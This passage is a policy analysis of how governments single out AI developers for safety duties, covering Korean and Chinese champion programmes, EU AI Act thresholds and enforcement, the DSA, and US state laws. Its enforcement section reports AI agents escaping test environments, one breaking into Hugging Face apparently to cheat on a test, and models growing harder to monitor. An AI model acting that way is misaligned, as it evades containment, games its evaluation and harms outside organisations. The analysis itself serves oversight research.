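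Safety duties come from a separate law, the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the systems trained with the most computation to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor safety incidents. Its implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. Other duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, depend on how a system is used. Selection for the sovereign AI programme does not affect any of these duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

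A rough calculation suggests that the champions fall below the Korean threshold of 10^26 operations. Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs* reports that SK Telecom planned to train its model on a cluster of just over 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Each chip can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the cluster reaches 40 percent of that peak, it does about 9 × 10^17 operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^25 in six months. That would cross the European threshold but reach only a seventh of the Korean one. Reaching 10^26 would take around three and a half years, though lower-precision arithmetic could halve that time and the team may get more chips.

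The ministry that runs the competition also administers the act, so it has an interest in a threshold that exempts its own champions. This does not prove that the threshold was chosen for that reason, since the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 used the same figure and the champions are small by world standards. According to Money Today (2026), on the day of the August results the ministry was considering a major restructuring of the programme because Korean models lagged behind leading foreign ones.

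### Investor, customer and regulator

The Chinese state can own part of a champion, buy its products and enforce the law against it. Cheng and Lim found that state shareholders owned an average of 6.17 percent of the 15 companies, and nothing in ten of them. But the state can influence companies in other ways. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms group, has a seat on iFlytek's board. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that runs the filing system, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Such "golden shares" often amount to about 1 percent and can carry a veto over investment plans or the choice of executives.

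A 1 percent stake gives a regulator little financial reason to be lenient, and growth targets probably matter more. Local officials' careers depend partly on economic growth and technological progress in their area, so cities compete for AI companies. In 2022 Wuhan became one of the first Chinese cities to license fully driverless commercial taxis, although no national law settled who was liable for an accident. Baidu had more than 400 driverless taxis there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Cheng and Lim see a gap in oversight, but one collision is not enough to establish an accident rate, and they give no figures for distance driven that would allow a comparison with human drivers.

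The state's several roles could also help safety. A government that sits on a company's board can learn about problems early, and one that buys its products can put conditions in the contract. In China, for example, contracts and regulations tightly limit what AI companies may do with government records. Cheng and Lim describe the overall relationship between the state and the companies as collaborative, with companies keeping control of daily business.

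A place on the list does not protect a company from the state either. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Three months later the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and TAL Education, its champion for smart education, lost about 70 percent of its market value in a day. The government was willing to hurt its champions over market power and schooling, but the Wuhan case suggests it may be more patient when the risk comes from the technology it wants to promote.

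### Protecting champions by moving the threshold

A government can also favour its own firms by changing who has to follow the rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed the European Commission to raise the AI Act's compute threshold for "systemic" AI models to reduce the burden on local companies. Along with Italy, they had opposed binding rules on such models during the 2023 negotiations over the act. A higher threshold would spare European developers such as France's Mistral but still cover the largest American models.

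The same change can have a good technical reason. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who often warns about AI risks, was among the experts who wanted the threshold revised. They also wanted developers to be able to argue that a model above the threshold was not dangerous. An outsider who saw only the new threshold could not tell which argument had led to it.

### The missing comparison group

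China's 2019 guidance and the Korean competition are each enough to refute the claim that selection by the state always brings safety duties. The Korean ministry's removal of Naver Cloud shows that a government can drop a selected company for breaking a condition. Such cases are much weaker evidence on whether selection made any company safer or more dangerous, because nobody knows what the same company would have done without it.

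The Chinese ministry chose companies that already led their fields, and DigiChina thinks their platforms would probably have appeared without central planning. The lenient treatment of some champions also seems to have little to do with the list. JD.com started testing drone deliveries in Shaanxi province in 2017 with the provincial government's support, two years before the ministry chose it. Meituan, a food-delivery company not on the list of 15, began similar trials in Shenzhen in 2021 and did not get national approval until 2023. It is equally hard to tell whether the list entrenched the champions. DeepSeek and Zhipu built some of China's best models without being on it, though they might have grown faster if they had been.

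Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public information captures only some of the state's influence, and they do not try to measure outcomes. Measuring them would require following the companies that applied and lost, but China's guidance provides only for announcing the winners. This would be easier in South Korea, where the names of the losing teams are public and the same ministry judged all ten. Ten teams are too few for statistical analysis, and Motif has been both rejected and selected, but a researcher could at least run the same safety tests on every team's models and see whether the state's choices were related to the results.

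## Laws that single out AI developers, models and services

Several laws in Europe and the United States impose safety duties on AI, each with its own test of size or capability. The EU's AI Act covers OpenAI's most heavily trained models, the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers ChatGPT, and California's SB 53 covers the company itself.

### How a model enters the European category

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left the 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51 unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows the old and new wording side by side.

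The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test, or of learning that its model will meet it.
2. With the notice, it can argue that this model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

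The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it interprets these rules. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips by then. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before its release. Bank regulators, by comparison, draw up their list from balance sheets that are almost a year old.

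A developer that wants an exception has to prove that its model falls short of the frontier, and can submit actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. It cannot argue that safeguards make a powerful model harmless, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses the risk and that safeguards are how the developer meets its duty to reduce it. The heavier duties apply while the Commission decides.

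The standard also rises as better models appear, but it is unclear how an older model would leave the category. The act gives a right to reassessment only for models that the Commission designated on its own judgement. A developer presents its other arguments when it first notifies the Commission.

The Commission's judgement is the second route to designation, and it can cover models below the threshold. The Commission weighs criteria in an annex to the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use also count, according to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.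 This route partly addresses Hacker and colleagues' concern about small models built deep into important services, but only if the Commission chooses to use it.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months, and every six months after that, if it has new and detailed reasons. If a developer never notified the Commission about a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model, treat the duties as having applied from the day the model met the test, and fine the company.

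By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published the list that Article 52 requires. One legal-practice website reported that the Commission had designated three models in May 2026, but no official announcement seems to confirm this. Without the list, researchers cannot tell exactly which models to compare with which.

### Counting the compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that it was unclear whether training compute should include the computation used to generate synthetic data, or a run that failed. The Commission's guidelines resolve the first question and much of the second. A developer generally counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even samples it discarded. The developer doesn't count computation that only taught its researchers something.

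The table applies this to a hypothetical model. The developer used one of its older models to write training examples and kept one in ten of them.

| Activity | Operations | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the examples, including the discarded nine-tenths | 2.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Further training after the main run | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Tests and red-teaming | 0.5 × 10^24 | No |
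| Research experiments that produced only lessons | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Original training of the older model | 20 × 10^24 | No |

The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. If the developer could have counted only the examples it kept, the total would have been 9.2 × 10^24 and the presumption would not have applied. The developer reports the total to two significant figures and describes its calculation.

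The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 percent of the reported estimate. If the developer had honestly estimated 9 × 10^24 operations, it would have been within that margin, although the true figure was 22 percent higher. A model with an estimate just below the 10^25 threshold could therefore use almost 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The estimate has to be the developer's best judgement, which rules out deliberate underestimates, but an outsider would find those hard to prove. Every operation counts the same whatever its numerical precision, so training with lower-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total.

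The last row of the table is the largest and the most debatable. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on expensive abilities cheaply. The stronger model's training does not count toward the threshold, so a company that distils another firm's model can stay far below it. It is less clear what happens when a company distils its own model. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one main training run as a single model throughout its life, which also stops the company from escaping the category by renaming an updated version.

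A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for the invented model is about 3.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations. A company that uses 2 × 10^24 to adapt it takes on no duties as a model provider, but one that uses 4 × 10^24 becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission. Its documentation and information on training data have to cover only the modification.

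If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. At 3.5 × 10^24, the company's legal status therefore depends on whether the original developer told it that figure.

The one-third rule is looser for very large models. A company could spend 9 × 10^25 operations modifying a model that took 3 × 10^26 to train and remain below the cutoff, even though that is nine times the compute that would put a new model in the category. The Commission reasons that the same change takes more compute on a bigger model, and it acknowledges that few modifications may reach a third at present. But a small amount of fine-tuning can strip out a model's safeguards, so the test is a poor way to tell whether a model has become more dangerous, though it is a reasonable way to tell whether it has gained new abilities. The guidelines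 describe the test as indicative, so the Commission could still treat a modification that uses much less compute as significant.

### The extra duties and the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models escape the documentation duties, but only if the model has no systemic risk. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

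- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, and also a case in which the model copies itself out.

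These duties are broad, and a developer can use the Code of Practice to show that it meets them. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission and member states judged it adequate. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and when the Code appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

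The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will mostly check whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that does not sign has to explain how its own measures meet the law, for example by comparing them with the Code line by line, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer whose models have no systemic risk can also sign the whole Code, much as a technology supplier not listed as critical can ask European financial supervisors to list it.

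Some of the Code's commitments deal with the company more than the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who is responsible for systemic risk. A provider must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and independently checking that this management works. It must also give the people who do these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report compares this with practice in other safety-critical industries. So although the AI Act lists models, its Code moves some way towards the firm-level supervision that Ball and Ramakrishnan want.

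Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the duties. The act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells, but a model that a laboratory uses only to speed up its own research may fall outside the duties. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify before training ends and with the Commission's view that, for risk assessment, a model's life starts with the main training run. No court has yet had to resolve this.

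### The Commission's powers

The obligations applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission now has three main powers over general-purpose models.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. The AI Office first did so on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and require access to the model through its programming interface or source code. It can do this when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it request changes. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models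 "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The clause of Article 93 on complying with the act covers the duties that all providers share, but not the four for models with systemic risk. Before the Commission can request measures against a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". This requirement protects developers from demands based on a hunch, but it also means that the AI Office needs enough skilled evaluators before it can use the power against models with systemic risk. The Commission can also negotiate with a developer and make the developer's promises legally binding.

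Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion. For one with €50 million, it is €15 million, or 30 percent of a year's sales. Another article of the act limits small companies' fines to the lower of two such amounts, but that rule doesn't cover fines on providers of general-purpose models. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, but a start-up that trains a very large model still risks a larger fine, relative to its size, than the established companies do.

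The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 threshold as under review. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, without a new law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Experts working with the European Commission (2025) have studied compute thresholds, other ways to classify models, and modified models. The quick procedure helps the threshold keep up with technology, but it also lets governments that want to spare their own developers focus their lobbying on the Commission.

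### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. Their providers had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU for each service, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The providers have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing systemic risks and undergoing a yearly independent audit. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's rate.

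The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. ChatGPT can search the web, but people also use it to write letters or talk about their problems, so the label may seem odd. Zalando lost in court on a similar point because it could not say which of its visitors had seen the part of the shop that the law covered.

The designation covers a service regardless of the model behind it. OpenAI could replace every model in ChatGPT and still have the same duties, while a rival chatbot with 20 million European users has none of them, even if it runs on a more capable model. This approach suits harms that grow with the number of users better than harms that a single user could cause.

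The two European lists also interact. According to the Commission's release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office enforces the AI Act's transparency rules and bans for AI systems inside services on the DSA list. It also does so when the same company makes both the system and the underlying model, while national authorities cover most other systems. DSA listing therefore changes little for ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both. It matters more for Reddit or Roblox if they build on another company's model.

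Under a recital of the AI Act, a model embedded in a service designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties through the DSA's risk management, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Designating a service under the DSA could therefore reduce the duties that the AI Act places on a designated model within it. How much depends on whether the Commission thinks that the DSA's risk management duty, which was written for platforms, covers the dangers of frontier models, such as help with biological weapons. The DSA's references to public health and public security are broad enough to support either view.

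### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and covers companies in two tiers. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

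A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This last requirement covers some activity that the European act may miss. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large developer might treat as a minor expense, although the damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit could be worse.

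California's approach is close to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan thought worth considering, except that it measures revenue and theirs would measure research spending. A laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells almost nothing could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and have only the lighter duties in California, while their test would cover it. Revenue is easier to measure, because companies already record it, auditors check it, and nobody has to decide which expenses count as AI research. Counting affiliates also prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by dividing itself into subsidiaries.

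New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 likewise combine a compute test with a revenue test, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's revenue threshold is also $500 million. Developers above it must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Development is also a trigger under the Illinois law, although the main disclosure duties start with deployment, according to Zhang Ying's legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026).

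California keeps no official list of large developers, so each company decides for itself whether the law applies. The California working group had warned of "null compliance" under such rules. Few people would dispute that the law covers OpenAI and Google, but a company near the revenue threshold, or one unsure how much compute went into fine-tuning, could quietly conclude that it is exempt. New York has opened a register for large developers, so officials can notice if a company known to train large models is missing from it.

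The American compute threshold, like South Korea's, is ten times the European one. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is in the European category but does not make its developer a frontier developer in California, even if the company earns billions. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations faces the full European duties and the lighter Californian ones.

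### The White House accord and three bills

The federal government has relied on naming companies instead of setting thresholds. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

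The six companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Naming companies avoids the need to count operations or revenue. But the published commitments include no test for when to add a seventh company, and Microsoft, which also trains its own models, is not among the six. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that objects can refuse or leave.

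Three proposals in Congress would replace voluntary commitments with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect license advanced models by requiring companies to get approval before releasing them. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

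### Comparing the lists

| Scheme | What it covers | Who decides | Test | Main extra duties | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, by presumption | A model | The developer notifies; the Commission rules on exceptions | More than 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Prove that the model is not among the most advanced |
| EU AI Act, by designation | A model | The Commission | Judgement on capability, reach and other criteria | The same | Ask for reassessment after six months |
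| Digital Services Act | A service | The Commission | 45 million monthly EU users | Risk assessment and reduction, yearly audit | Stay below the threshold for a full year |
| California SB 53, upper tier | A developer | The developer applies the test itself | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | Revenue at or below $500 million in the previous year |
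| New York RAISE Act | A developer | The developer registers | Compute, and revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Revenue below the line |
| Illinois SB 315 | A developer | The developer applies the test itself | Compute and revenue | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Compute or revenue below the line |
| White House accord | Six named companies | The companies and the White House | Agreement | Safety team, outside auditor | Withdraw |

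None of these ways off the list rewards a developer for making its models safer, and the global bank score likewise doesn't reward a bank for becoming safer. This makes sense for AI because if strong safeguards took a model off the list, the duty to maintain them would also end, and the developer could drop them.

Leaving a designation could still affect safety indirectly, through what a company does to get out. GE Capital shrank and ended up with safer funding. A chatbot that loses users probably does less harm in total. But a developer may leave the European category by distilling a larger model into a smaller one with nearly the same abilities, and a developer whose revenue falls below $500 million may have less money for safety while its models stay the same. Of the tests in the table, the number of users comes closest to requiring a firm to reduce the harm that put it on the list before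 it can leave, but only for harms that grow with the audience.

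## First enforcement records for large AI developers

The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the AI Act on 2 August 2026. By 6 December, it had sent AI developers several rounds of questions but had not announced a formal investigation or a fine. The questions show what the office thinks is worth asking and how much it depends on developers for answers, but it is too early to tell from them whether the act has made any developer safer.

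### What the AI Office has asked

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August in two sets, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security: how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

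The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish that summary, whether or not its model is dangerous, so the office cannot spend all its time on the listed models. A company that does not answer gets a second request, and the Commission can then fine it for not responding.

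Two incidents from the summer soon took up much of the office's attention. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the test it was taking. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

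Both developers handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the office later asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their safety and security practices. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

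Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

### Who checks the answers

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, according to a Commission official. The regulation and compliance team had 34 and the AI safety team 38. If the safety team divided itself equally among ten developers, each would get fewer than four people, who would also have to do the team's other work. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

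Outside experts make up some of the difference. In June the Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, most of them academics, for two years. They contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Procedural rules in force since 10 August set out how a developer must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission selects independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces these rules.

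Without such an evaluation, the office relies mostly on what developers declare about themselves, including their estimates of training compute and their test results. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on such declarations and asked the leaders to build the capacity to verify them. If the office requests more information, it gets another declaration. The Hugging Face breach is easier to check than most incidents because the victim had its own records. If a model escapes and harms nobody, the developer may be the only one with evidence of it.

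### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. TechInformed noted that the first list had no Chinese companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek are still not on the list.

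An earlier copy of the European Commission's list had 28 names. The current list omits eight of them, including Lawise and the Cyber Institute, and adds one. The Commission does not explain the removals on its page, but the firms are little known, and some may never have supplied a general-purpose model.

The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which developers pose the most risk. Several signatories are small firms that probably train models far below the systemic-risk threshold, while Meta and the strongest Chinese developers have not signed. The AI Act still binds these non-signatories if they offer models in Europe, but the AI Office needs more time to check them.

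### How long the platform cases took

The DSA has a longer enforcement record. In April 2023 the Commission listed the first 19 services under it, including X, Facebook and Instagram.

| Step | X | Facebook and Instagram (scam advertisements) | OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties began | August 2023 | August 2023 | August 2025 |
| Commission could enforce them | August 2023 | August 2023 | August 2026 |
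| Formal proceedings | December 2023 | April 2024 | None by 6 December 2026 |
| First preliminary finding | July 2024 | December 2026 | None |
| Fine | December 2025 (€120 million) | None yet | None |

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, against X, two years after opening proceedings. At that pace, an AI case opened in January 2027 would end around January 2029, by which time the developer would have replaced the models concerned several times. The fine also concerned fairly simple breaches: misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The Commission could prove these without deciding whether X had done enough about a systemic risk.

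The Meta case tests that harder duty. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns advertisements that lead users to fraudulent payment pages. Some of the advertisements use AI-generated images of public figures who seem to recommend an investment. The Commission found that millions of these advertisements had been seen billions of times in the EU. It also concluded that Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged across the company's first four yearly assessments.

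If that finding stands, a listed firm can assess a danger every year without reducing it. Meta can still reply, and nobody knows how many scam advertisements there would have been without the listing. The yearly independent audits did not settle the matter either. Platforms choose and pay their own auditors. Under the Commission's auditing rules, a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one minor failure can get the same overall opinion as one that neglects a serious risk.

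The Commission seems to expect slow cases under the AI Act too. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing fines, up to a total of ten years. Companies would see the case file only through outside advisers.

Delay may also have political causes. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most developers subject to the AI Act's heaviest duties are American, so almost any fine on them could turn into a trade dispute. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

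### The exemption for testing

The summer incidents exposed a gap in the AI Act. As quoted by Apollo Research, the Act exempts research, testing or development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but a model can escape during that period.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. A Commission official answered that the AI Office would not enforce the act in the testing phase, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports both views. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,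 Anthropic* (2026) repeats them and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The wording of the exemption favours Scannell, because it depends on whether a company has released the model, not on what the model does to others. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which covers systemic risks from development as well as use. It could argue that the company failed to cover its tests in its risk assessment. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the cases see this as a possible route. But the duty binds the provider of a model, and a company becomes one by putting the model on the market, so the argument works best against a developer that was testing a model it already sold.

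Two other arguments are inconclusive. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out, and an escaped agent is in the real world. But that rule seems meant for deliberate trials, and nobody planned these escapes. Second, Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, reads the exemption as ending once a company deploys a model internally. That reading is unclear for general-purpose models, because the relevant clause mentions only placing them on the market.

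Timing adds a further complication. OpenAI's breach happened after the duties began but before the Commission could enforce them.

The exemption depends on timing, so a developer can be outside the act one day and inside it the next with the same model, staff and test environment. A broader reading of the act would close this gap but could cover people whom legislators wanted to exempt. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a 2025 paper, warns that researchers who publish models alongside their papers might already face the same rules as Meta or Google but lack the time, budget or expertise to follow them.

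American authorities faced no such exemption. In the autumn the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents. A legal non-profit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Neither the FTC's demand nor the lawsuit required a list of dangerous developers.

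### Whether the lists name the right developers

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN and The Indian Express reported. Any sensible threshold would include all four developers. In this small sample, the lists in Europe and California cover the companies where the incidents occurred.

But these companies also run the most tests and get the most scrutiny. Anthropic found its incidents by looking for them. It explained in a September assessment that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A small developer might never have looked. As a made-up example, if models escaped ten times at unlisted developers and the public had a 10 percent chance of hearing about each escape, there would be a 35 percent chance of hearing about none. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific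 Panel's experts told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.

The incidents are better evidence of whether listed developers are safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the Code about a year before their models escaped, so a signed promise to manage systemic risk did not prevent the escapes. Meta, which had not signed, had the same problem. Four companies are too few to compare signatories with non-signatories, and no regulator could yet enforce the duties when the first escapes happened.

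### Developers' own safety frameworks

A law that makes a developer follow its own safety framework works only if the framework stays strict. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside rule stopped them. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, does not list the cases.

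In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change, but the clause still lets the least careful competitor influence how careful OpenAI has to be, which is the racing problem in Gan's model.

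A developer that changes its framework is not always retreating from safety. Developers wrote the first versions before they knew which tests worked, and some early promises may have been impractical. Most of the changes ARI criticizes also came before any law required a framework, so they are evidence about voluntary promises rather than designation. However, California's SB 53 still lets a large developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

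### Withdrawing models without a list

The strongest action against a large developer in 2026 came from the US federal government, which has no designation law for AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may buy or use, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, and ARI describes it in much the same way, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

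The withdrawal lasted 19 days. The Financial Stability Oversight Council took 17 months to designate MetLife, but the insurer could then argue in court that the Council had not followed its own published guidance. In June 2026 the government had published no criteria that Anthropic could check the decision against, and as of early November it was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information.

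The state acted without a list, and faster than any listing procedure would have allowed. It could do so partly because only a few companies build the most advanced models and officials already knew which ones. The disadvantage is that other developers cannot tell from the episode what they would have to change to avoid the same treatment. The public record also does not make clear whether the models that came back on 1 July were any safer than those Anthropic had withdrawn.

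Export law is also not well suited to safety because it deals with who has access to a model. It can help when foreign hackers might misuse a model, but it gives officials much less power over one that escapes from a laboratory in California.

### Signs of entrenchment

There is even less evidence on entrenchment. The best-known cost estimates are for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, not for the most capable models. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by Andrea Renda, estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The higher set-up figure is 6.6 percent of revenue for a company with sales of €5 million a year.

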